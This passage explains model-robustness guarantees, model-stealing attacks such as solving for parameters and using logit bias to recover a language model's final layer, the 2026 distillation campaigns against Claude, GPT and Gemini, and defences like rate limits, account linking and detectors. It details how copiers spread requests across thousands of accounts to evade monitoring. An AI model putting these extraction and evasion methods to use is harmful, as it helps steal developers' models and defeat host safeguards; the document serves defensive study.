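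Adding noise also lowers accuracy. One ImageNet classifier got 67% of unaltered images right, and for 49% of images its answer was both correct and guaranteed up to a radius of 0.5. The classifier that did best at a radius of 1.0 got 57% of unaltered images right and gave correct, guaranteed answers for 37%. The robust accuracy of 62.1% in the RobustBench table is higher and covers much larger changes, since changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 4 levels can produce a change with a length of about 6.1. But that accuracy was measured against only four particular attacks, so it doesn't guarantee that others would fail.

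### Guarantees for images and text together

Smoothing counts how often a model gives each answer, but a model that writes sentences seldom gives exactly the same answer twice. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by using a second model to sort the answers into classes. For content moderation, the system adds noise to the image, keeps the text fixed and collects the model's answers. The second model labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless", and the system counts the labels. For a robot, the classes could be commands such as opening or closing its gripper.

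The second model will sometimes apply the wrong label. Suppose it does so with probability e, and a share q of its labels are "harmless". If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the true share of harmless answers is:

p = (q − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is about 0.94. Random mistakes make the vote look closer than it is, so the system can safely use the lower figure of 0.9. The calculation doesn't hold if the mistakes depend on what the answers say. For example, an attack could make the first model write harmful answers in wording that the second model usually accepts, which would produce mistakes in one direction only.

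Seferis and colleagues also show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough, with only a small average reduction in the guaranteed radius. This matters a great deal for models that take seconds to write an answer. The reduction is greatest when almost all the noisy copies agree. Under Cohen and colleagues' formula, 100 unanimous votes support a radius of about 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence, compared with almost 4σ for 100,000.

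This guarantee covers only changes to the image. An attacker may also change the text, and a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be abusive together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate guarantees for image and text don't generally combine into one for both. For example, if a filter correctly flags 90% of the noisy versions of an abusive post, a small change to the image might reduce that to 60%, and so might a small change to the caption. The filter would still flag a majority after either change alone, but both together could take it below half.

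Delattre and colleagues calculate the worst case when the image and text are both altered. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image, makes random changes to the words, and finds how far the filter's score could fall for a given number of altered words and size of image change. They also tested an existing approach, which classifies random fragments of the image and text, on examples that were abusive only in combination. It could not guarantee the result for any of them, because the fragments often lost the connection between picture and words that made the post abusive.

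## Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who wants to fool a secret model can compute perturbations on a substitute, and the secret model's answers are good training data for it. A copy is also useful in itself, because whoever holds it no longer pays for each request and the original developer cannot cut them off.

Some copiers want the model's exact parameters. Others want a copy that gives the same answer as the original to any input, even when that answer is wrong, because such a copy helps them plan attacks. A business rival usually wants only a useful capability, such as writing good software. If the original gets 3% of statistics problems wrong, the rival would rather have a copy that gets them right.

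### Solving for the parameters of a small model

By 2016, several companies let customers train small models on their servers and charge other people to query them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a paying user could use school algebra to work out the exact parameters of some of these models.

One common type was logistic regression. It computes a score s as a linear classifier does, then turns the score into a probability p. With two inputs, the formulas are:

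s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The services returned p to many decimal places, and anyone can reverse the second formula to get the score back:

s = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The attacker chose the inputs, so the only unknowns are the weights and the constant b. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, and each query gives one linear equation. The attacker therefore needs d + 1 queries to solve for them all.

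Suppose a small model estimates the probability that an invoice is fraudulent from its amount in thousands of dollars (x₁) and the number of earlier invoices from the same supplier (x₂). Three queries are enough:

| Amount | Earlier invoices | Probability of fraud | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.182 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.091 | −2.3 |

The first row gives b = −2.0. The second score is 0.5 higher, so w₁ = 0.5, and the third is 0.3 lower, so w₂ = −0.3. The attacker can now calculate the model's scores without querying it. For example, a $6,000 invoice from a supplier with two earlier invoices would score 0.4, or a 60% chance of fraud. A dishonest supplier could also calculate how small an invoice has to be to pass.

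Tramèr and colleagues tried their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. BigML offered decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and don't reduce to a set of equations. But each path through a tree usually ended in a different confidence value, so the researchers could change one part of an input at a time and see when it followed a new path. Copying one tree took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. At BigML's minimum prices, those queries cost between 40 cents and $20, depending on the subscription. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

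An obvious defence is to return the answer without the probability. The researchers could still build copies of several types of model that matched the original on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

These methods do not scale to language models. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, solving equations takes one to four queries per parameter, and the attacker has to know the model's architecture. Even at the low end, a model with 13 billion parameters would take 13 billion queries. The equations would also be far from linear, because a language model passes its input through many layers that apply nonlinear functions.

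### Recovering the last layer of a language model

One part of a language model is linear. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that ignores the complicated layers and works backwards from the output.

After processing a prompt x, the model has a list of h numbers, called the hidden state g(x). The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit:

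z = W · g(x)

A last step converts the scores z into probabilities. The model's width, h, is 4,096 in Meta's LLaMA 7B, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The model computes all 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens shows why this matters. The scores for each prompt are a point in three-dimensional space, but every point lies on the same flat plane. The scores for any third prompt are therefore a weighted sum of the scores for two suitable prompts. An attacker who doesn't know the width can keep sending prompts until each new list of scores is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is the width.

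Computers round numbers, so real lists never line up perfectly. The researchers measured how much the lists varied in each independent direction and looked for where the variation suddenly dropped to almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

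The same calculation recovers the final layer, though in a scrambled form. The attacker gets W · G, where G is an unknown square matrix. Further queries cannot fully determine G, because a model with the scrambled layer and correspondingly unscrambled hidden states would give exactly the same scores:

(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(x)) = W · g(x)

No commercial service returned all the scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias that developers used to steer what a model wrote. The researchers used it to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, then subtracted the amount they had added. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they could reconstruct all the scores relative to the reference token.

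With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. They did not extract the final layers of the newest three, so the costs of extracting those layers are estimates.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
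| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The attack was cheap but recovered only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the matrix W would hold about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before W and no immediate practical use for W itself. A rival could still use the width as a clue to the model's total size, which developers often keep secret.

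OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers calculated that the attack is ten times cheaper when one request can both adjust the scores and show the probabilities, so a host could make it more expensive by allowing either feature but not both in the same request.

*Can't Hide Behind the API*, another extraction study from 2024, instead copied the behaviour of commercial embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts. The imitations started from BERT, a free language model, and learned from the outputs of models sold by Cohere and OpenAI. Renting the hardware to train them cost under $300. Cohere's model was easier to imitate, probably because Cohere had also started from a version of BERT.

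### Distillation, step by step

A rival can reproduce a model's capability without its parameters by training its own model, the student, on answers from the original, the teacher. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term "distillation" comes from 2015 work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean and at first had a narrower meaning. In that original sense, the student learned to match all the teacher's probabilities. After "The invoice is", a teacher might give 60% to "overdue", 30% to "unpaid" and 10% to "paid", and the student would learn from all three numbers. A customer who sees only text gets one of those words per answer and has to collect many answers to learn the proportions.

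Suppose a company wants its model to be better at statistics. A basic version of the process goes as follows:

1. The company chooses prompts. It takes problems from textbooks, changes the numbers and the settings, and perhaps has the teacher invent more.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with their working.
3. It filters them, removing duplicates, refusals and answers with the wrong final result. For programming tasks, it can run the code and keep only what works.
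4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so each step makes the teacher's next word slightly more probable.
5. It tests the student on new problems, finds the topics where it is weak, and writes more prompts about those.

The company can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to each problem, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like those that scored well. In this case, the teacher may never write an answer for the student to copy.

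None of these requests has to break a content rule, because the theft happens later, when the company trains on the answers using its own computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of such a request, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Plenty of honest customers write similar prompts, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

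Prompts that try to expose a model's hidden reasoning are a partial exception. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the host may show the user only a summary of that reasoning. A filter can look for requests for the full version, because the host has decided to withhold it.

Legitimate distillation uses the same steps, as when a developer turns its own large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The text of a question and its answer doesn't show whether the teacher model's owner has given permission.

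### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic published its accusations on 23 February 2026, attributing more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot had similar interests and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.

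Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes it hard to tell from an account who is behind a particular request.

Anthropic used IP addresses, payment methods, request timing and other request metadata to identify the developers. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans, and some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Such evidence could settle the question, but Anthropic described it without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

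Google and OpenAI also made accusations. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that campaigns based in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, ASIS International reported.

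OpenAI reported a different kind of campaign on 30 September. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated its models into reproducing the models' protected reasoning in a readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of four each, too few to make an account look busy. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

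OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. That makes its attribution harder to assess than Anthropic's.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusations the same month in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", and software that switches to another route when a host blocks one. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi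 K3 model.

Some of the agencies' details are less incriminating than they appear. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to use it. They also report that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to write and analyse its internal software. That may have broken Anthropic's access rules, but it is different from training a model on Claude Code's output.

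### How the accused responded

*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Chinese government rejected the US claims about Moonshot in July and insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific reply, joking that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

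The joke is right about pretraining, which takes much longer, but fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes at the end of training and can be much quicker. Fable was also known before July. Xu (2026) mentions "the Mythos/Fable drama" in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, an essay dated 16 June. That doesn't prove Moonshot had access any earlier, but it makes the 15-day window a weak defence. Moonshot could also have learned from older versions of Claude, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

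Several AI experts criticised the accusations for other reasons. Some called them "political" or "reckless", and said that the US officials had given no justification and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right about copyright, "theft" would be the wrong word, but taking answers under a false identity could still breach the terms a customer agreed to.

### What a student gains

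Besides alleging that the copying took place, the three agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much data the companies took, not how much it affected their models. The agencies also write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, yet they date R1's release to early 2025. Anything DeepSeek took after that could have helped only later versions.

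Distillation saves work because a strong teacher model supplies worked examples straight away. Developers otherwise spend a great deal finding out which examples and rewards turn a raw pretrained model into a good assistant. The NSA, CISA and FBI consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that copying keeps China an "even faster follower" of American AI.

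The teacher's reasoning seems to be especially valuable. OpenAI reports an experiment on this in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI trained some copies of the same student on the teacher's exact reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that this was after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning.

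This is good evidence that hidden reasoning is worth stealing, but weaker evidence about how much rivals gain from copying, because both groups learned from the teacher. Measuring that gain would require a third group with the same computing power but no teacher. The result also suggests that ordinary answers, which made up much of what the companies allegedly collected, are less valuable than hidden reasoning.

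The teacher's answers show a student only how the teacher handles the questions it was asked, not how to behave on subjects that never came up. They also don't contain the teacher's training data, its architecture or the methods its developer used to build it. The d + 1 equations were enough to copy a logistic regression because it has a fixed form and few unknowns. Large language models have so many parameters that two of them can agree on millions of answers and still differ on the next question.

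The student also has to be a capable model already. The agencies measure the copied text in billions of tokens, whereas even the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned took 260 billion tokens to pretrain. This comparison understates the value of distilled tokens, which are far more useful than average web text, but they can't replace pretraining. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Anthropic similarly argues that copying on this scale requires advanced chips.

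Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, doubts that the effect is as large as the accusers suggest. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that Chinese developers are not using the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much and the gain would be small when the grading is unreliable anyway. He accepts that DeepSeek and others put Claude into a process of this kind, but not that it made much difference. Anthropic's figures fit that view of DeepSeek, which accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, but they cover only Anthropic's own models.

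Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* also attributes China's lead in open-weight models to Chinese developers' own researchers, computing power and pretrained models. Sequoia is an investment firm with money at stake in the industry, but its conclusion that distillation can't explain the whole lead is hard to dispute, since someone had to build the student models before training them on another model's answers.

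Distillation probably benefits some companies more than others. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese developers, including the three that Anthropic accused, and concluded that the independent ones distil because they are short of good data. Developers owned by large technology companies can use data from their parent's other businesses, so Xu's essay predicts that blocking distillation would affect them much less. Xu thought these companies might also distil and noted that Anthropic had not caught any, but three months later the US agencies named Alibaba.

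### Missing safeguards and commercial motives

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that distillation is a safety problem as well as a loss of business, because a copy can acquire a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. Part of this argument follows from how distillation works. Filters, account bans and monitoring operate outside the model, so a student model trained on its answers does not inherit them. The student could learn refusals from examples, but a copier who wants programming skills has no reason to ask for them and will probably delete any that turn up. If the copier then publishes the student as an open-weight model, nobody can add the missing controls to every downloaded version.

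A copier can still train its own safeguards into the student, as the developer of any new model must, so the copied model's safety depends on what its developer does afterward. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write replies on sensitive political topics, which suggests that it wanted to add restraints of its own, although not ones meant to prevent misuse. The stronger worry is that distillation could give a careless developer a dangerous skill sooner than independent research would.

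CNAS points to Chinese military and security agencies that already use models from DeepSeek and other developers. This shows who might benefit from a more capable Chinese model, but not that the abilities those agencies rely on came from American models.

The companies making the safety argument also sell the answers that copiers collect, and they lose customers to cheap rivals. Anthropic also uses its report to argue for export controls on chips, saying that copying makes the controls look less effective than they are. In a commentary on the dispute, Fudan University (2026) argues that the United States also wants the competitive order in frontier AI to keep serving its own interests. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert warns that talk of "distillation attacks" could make an ordinary research technique sound criminal and lead to hasty laws.

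The companies' contracts restrict much more than the copying of dangerous skills, though a commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong. A reader's comment on Lambert's newsletter points out that the clause against using outputs to build competing models applies to everyone and is older than the dispute with DeepSeek. American academics and developers of open models used to worry about it too. Sequoia notes that, oddly, a Western developer may lawfully train on the outputs of a Chinese open model but not on those of GPT or Claude. A small American company that used Claude's answers to train a competing assistant for summarising invoices would face the same ban as one that wanted to copy Claude's skill at breaking into computers.

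## Rate limits, account checks and restricted answers

A contract can forbid customers from training on a model's answers, but it does little to stop someone who signed up under a false name. Hosts therefore try to make copying slower and easier to notice. They also withhold the parts of an answer that are most useful for training.

### How a rate limiter works

A rate limiter caps how quickly an account can send requests. One common design is the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to send a request, not pieces of text, so "permits" is a clearer word for them. Each account has a bucket that holds up to C permits, and the host adds new ones at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. When a request arrives, the limiter works out how many permits the account has:

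permits now = min(C, permits left after the last request + r × time since then)

If the account has at least one permit, the limiter takes one and passes the request to the model. Otherwise it rejects or delays the request.

Suppose an account's bucket holds up to 20 permits and gains one a minute, and each request uses one permit. If the bucket is full at 9:00 and the customer sends 15 requests, five permits remain. By 9:10 the bucket has 15, so if the customer then sends 18 requests at once, 15 go through and three don't. Over any period T, at most C + rT requests can go through, where C is the bucket's capacity and r is the rate at which it gains permits. In this example, the limit is 1,460 requests in a day.

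A count of requests doesn't measure how much text each one produces. To estimate the size of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, far more than a short question and answer would use. A host can account for this by requiring more permits for longer exchanges.

OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit software security organisation, gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At one query a minute, the attack would take about a week. That gives the host time to notice it, but only if someone is monitoring use. OWASP therefore advises hosts to log every breach of a limit and consider whether it is part of an attack. An attacker who wants to go faster has to pay for more accounts. Delay also makes the stolen answers less valuable, because a rival may still be collecting them when a better teacher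 model comes out.

### Sixteen million requests, a few hundred at a time

The campaigns against Claude show what a limit on each account misses. The 16 million exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 per account

At one request a minute, a single account would need about 30 years to send 16 million requests. With 24,000 accounts under the same limit, each would send about 667 requests and finish in about 11 hours. To make the collection take a year, the host would have to limit each account to fewer than two requests a day, which would make the service useless to most honest customers.

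The number of exchanges per account varied widely between campaigns. Anthropic puts the number of accounts behind Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the hundreds. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, at least five times the overall average. A strict limit on each account might have slowed Moonshot, but it would not have affected the July campaign against OpenAI, which used four prompts per user.

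OWASP also recommends capping total use across all accounts. This limits the size of a distributed attack, but once the total is reached, honest customers lose service too, because the cap doesn't separate their requests from the attackers'. A cap at one host also doesn't cover requests that attackers send through other providers.

### Linking accounts and checking identities

A limit works much better if the host can apply it to a whole group of accounts. A shared limit of 100 requests a minute would be generous for one customer, but it would have stretched the collection of 16 million exchanges to almost four months, however many accounts the copiers opened.

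The hard part is working out which accounts belong together. The signs Anthropic used, such as network addresses, payment methods and timing, can all have innocent explanations. Students at a university share network addresses, employees share a company card, and many automated programs start work on the hour. If the host groups any two accounts that share one feature, it could link thousands of strangers who use the same busy network address. Requiring several links reduces that risk but makes it easier for careful copiers to avoid detection.

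Identity checks make it more expensive to replace a banned account, which the reseller networks do whenever they lose one, according to Anthropic. The sooner the host closes an account, the more a false identity adds to the cost of each request. If a convincing false identity costs $20, for example, it adds 3 cents per request when the host closes the account after 667 requests, and 30 cents when the host closes it after 67.

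Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. A document check can expose a fake identity, but not a real company that passes its access to someone else. Linking a reseller's accounts may identify the reseller without revealing who ordered the copying.

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI make three recommendations to American AI companies. The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance and a subscription that is used far more than its price would suggest. The agencies allege that Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their staff. The second recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the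 answers are less useful to them. The third is to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because each may see only part of a campaign.

### Why accurate detectors raise false alarms

None of these signs proves that an account belongs to a copier. A host can use a classifier to combine them into a score for each account or session. But as with the backdoor scanner, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms when its targets are rare.

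Suppose a host has one million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to copiers. The classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alerts: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alerts: 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

Just over half of the flagged accounts are honest. The share of alerts that are correct is the classifier's precision. If π is the share of accounts that belong to copiers, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

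precision = dπ ÷ (dπ + f(1 − π))

If only 100 of the million accounts belonged to copiers, the same classifier's precision would fall from 50% to 9%.

A second check on the flagged accounts can help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first classifier and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 980 copiers' accounts and about one honest user's account flagged. In practice, the mistakes are likely to overlap, because an honest researcher who runs thousands of test questions through a model every night looks unusual by almost any measure.

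The host's response should therefore depend on how sure it is. OWASP suggests milder steps, such as closer monitoring or slower service, as well as blocking. Slowing service for 999 honest customers during an investigation is a nuisance, but closing their accounts could stop their businesses from working.

### Testing a detector on simulated attackers

The error rates are hard to measure because a host rarely finds out for certain who was copying. Lee therefore simulated a fictional AI company and its customers, where the true status of every account was known. The simulation included honest users and several kinds of attacker, some of whom worked together in campaigns.

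Lee gave copiers and heavy honest users quite similar habits:

| Typical behaviour | Copier | Heavy honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 4 | 5 |
| Requests per session | 33 | 25 |
| Sessions sent by software through an API | 95% | 25% |
| Variation in the time between requests | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Score for covering new topics | 0.50 | 0.20 |

These figures are Lee's assumptions, drawn from published estimates and general knowledge of the field. A copier sends requests at more regular intervals and covers a subject more systematically, but the number of requests is little help in identifying one.

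Lee trained a classifier on labels from account suspensions, the kind a company would normally have. These labels included wrongly accused customers, missed attackers and long delays. Lee then scored the classifier against three sets of labels. The main measure combines precision and recall (the share of attackers caught) across every possible threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the attackers' share of the sessions.

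| Labels used for scoring | Attackers' share of sessions | Precision-recall area | Recall with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True status | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% |
| Confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% |
| Everyday company records | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% |

The classifier was more accurate than the records, so a company that relied on its own records to judge detectors could discard a good one and would have trouble telling good ones from mediocre ones.

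The score of 0.993 is probably too optimistic for real traffic, as Lee acknowledges. Lee programmed the simulated copiers to cover topics systematically and the less skilled attackers to share equipment, and the classifier relied heavily on those features. Attackers were also fairly common in the simulation, so 77% of alerts were correct at a 1% false alarm rate. If attackers had made up only 0.1% of sessions, about 9% of alerts would have been correct at the same error rates.

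Identifying the type of attack was harder than spotting that something was wrong. Because about 98% of sessions were honest, a rule that picked the most probable category almost never picked distillation. Lee then gave each category its own threshold and required near-certainty before treating a session as honest. This raised the F1 score for distillation from 0 to 0.65. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

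Confirmation can also come too late. In the simulation, only 10% of distillation sessions receive a label, after a median delay of about 90 days. The main phase of collection lasts a median of about 33 days, so the copier has often finished before the company has a confirmed case to learn from. Real investigations can be faster. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. OpenAI stopped the July campaign within the month, but it dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, which gave the operators about three weeks.

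### The limits of watching requests

Better classifiers and cleaner labels would not solve everything, because there is a mathematical limit on what any test can infer from the requests alone. Let P be the probability distribution of an honest account's requests and Q the distribution of a copier's. For any test with detection rate d and false alarm rate f:

d − f ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The test flags this account" is one such event, so the inequality holds. If a copier sends exactly the same mix of requests as honest customers, the distance is zero and every test flags both equally often, no matter how much computing power the host has.

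When the requests are independent, the distance for n requests is at most n times the distance for one, so an account that sends only a few requests is hard to classify. For example, if statistics problems make up 2% of honest customers' requests and 12% of a copier's, and the requests are otherwise alike, the distance for a single request is 0.10.

Of 667 requests from one account, about 13 will be statistics problems if the account is honest and about 80 if it belongs to the copier, so the host can easily tell the two apart. An account that sends only four requests will probably send no statistics problems in either case. If the host flags every four-request account with at least two statistics problems, it will catch 7.3% of the copier's four-request accounts and wrongly flag 0.23% of the honest ones.

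The host can recover the lost evidence by linking the accounts. If a copier sends four requests from each of 4,000 accounts, the group's requests will include about 1,920 statistics problems, compared with about 320 from the same number of honest accounts. To see this difference, the host must know which accounts to count together, and it has to learn that largely from payment records, network addresses and other information outside the requests.

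A copier can also hide by mixing in ordinary requests, but has to pay for them. A copier who wants only statistics problems and keeps them to 12% of all requests already pays for about seven other requests for each useful one. A copier who resells access can hide among real customers' requests instead, which the customers pay for.

### Giving away less in each answer

A host that cannot identify who is copying its model can make every answer less useful for training a copy. Hiding the probabilities had this effect for the small models that Tramèr and colleagues copied. Language model developers now put much of their effort into protecting the model's reasoning.

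Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data attackers collect by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026).

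The result is encouraging but hard to check from outside. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, describes it as a drop in suspected extraction, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers moved to accounts Anthropic has not linked to them, the count would fall even though the copying continued. Copiers may also still collect ordinary answers about as much as before, even if they steal less reasoning.

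A 90% cut leaves ten times as many tokens as a 99% cut. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens. A 90% cut would have left 15 to 40 billion, similar to the 20 billion tokens in a fine-tuning dataset for the open model Olmo 3. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 to 4 billion. The comparison is rough, partly because the estimate covers whole exchanges and not just reasoning. Interconnects also points out that a teacher model's outputs can be tricky to use and sometimes make the student model worse.

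In November, OpenAI reported an even larger drop on a different measure, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation. O'Shei writes that these attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both figures are averages from OpenAI's internal tests (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026).

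Two of OpenAI's changes are rules on individual requests. Classifiers look for leaked reasoning in whatever the model sends to outside programs. If a caller edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. However, the 0.2% comes from attacks that OpenAI chose, and attackers who study the new rules may do better.

OpenAI combines these rules with training that makes the model resist extraction and with investigations of coordinated campaigns.

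Small models can still learn from a stronger model when its full reasoning is hidden. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, without giving it the stronger model's full reasoning. On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3-4B completed 7% of the tasks before this training. Training on the actions of a larger open-weight model raised that to 18%, and adding short summaries of its reasoning raised it to 35%.

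The researchers then used a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, as the teacher. Using only Luna's visible outputs and the summaries OpenAI gives customers, the student reached 48% on AppWorld. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, rose from 3% to 28%.

OpenAI's own experiment showed that protecting the exact reasoning still makes copying less effective, but summaries of the reasoning also carry a lot of useful information. A host could withhold the summaries too, but honest customers would then see much less. The gains that Kopiczko and colleagues report are for small student models that started from low scores, so a rival with a strong model of its own might gain less.

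### Changing the answers for suspected copiers

The agencies' second recommendation, giving suspected copiers slightly worse answers, goes further than withholding information because the copiers may train on those answers without realising it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues study a version in which the host modifies the teacher model's written reasoning to deter unauthorised distillation.

The advisory describes copiers using elaborate quality tests to look for countermeasures such as these. A deliberate mistake in a program might never reach the student model, because copiers can discard code that fails. The tactic should work better for answers that are hard to check, such as legal analysis or advice on strategy.

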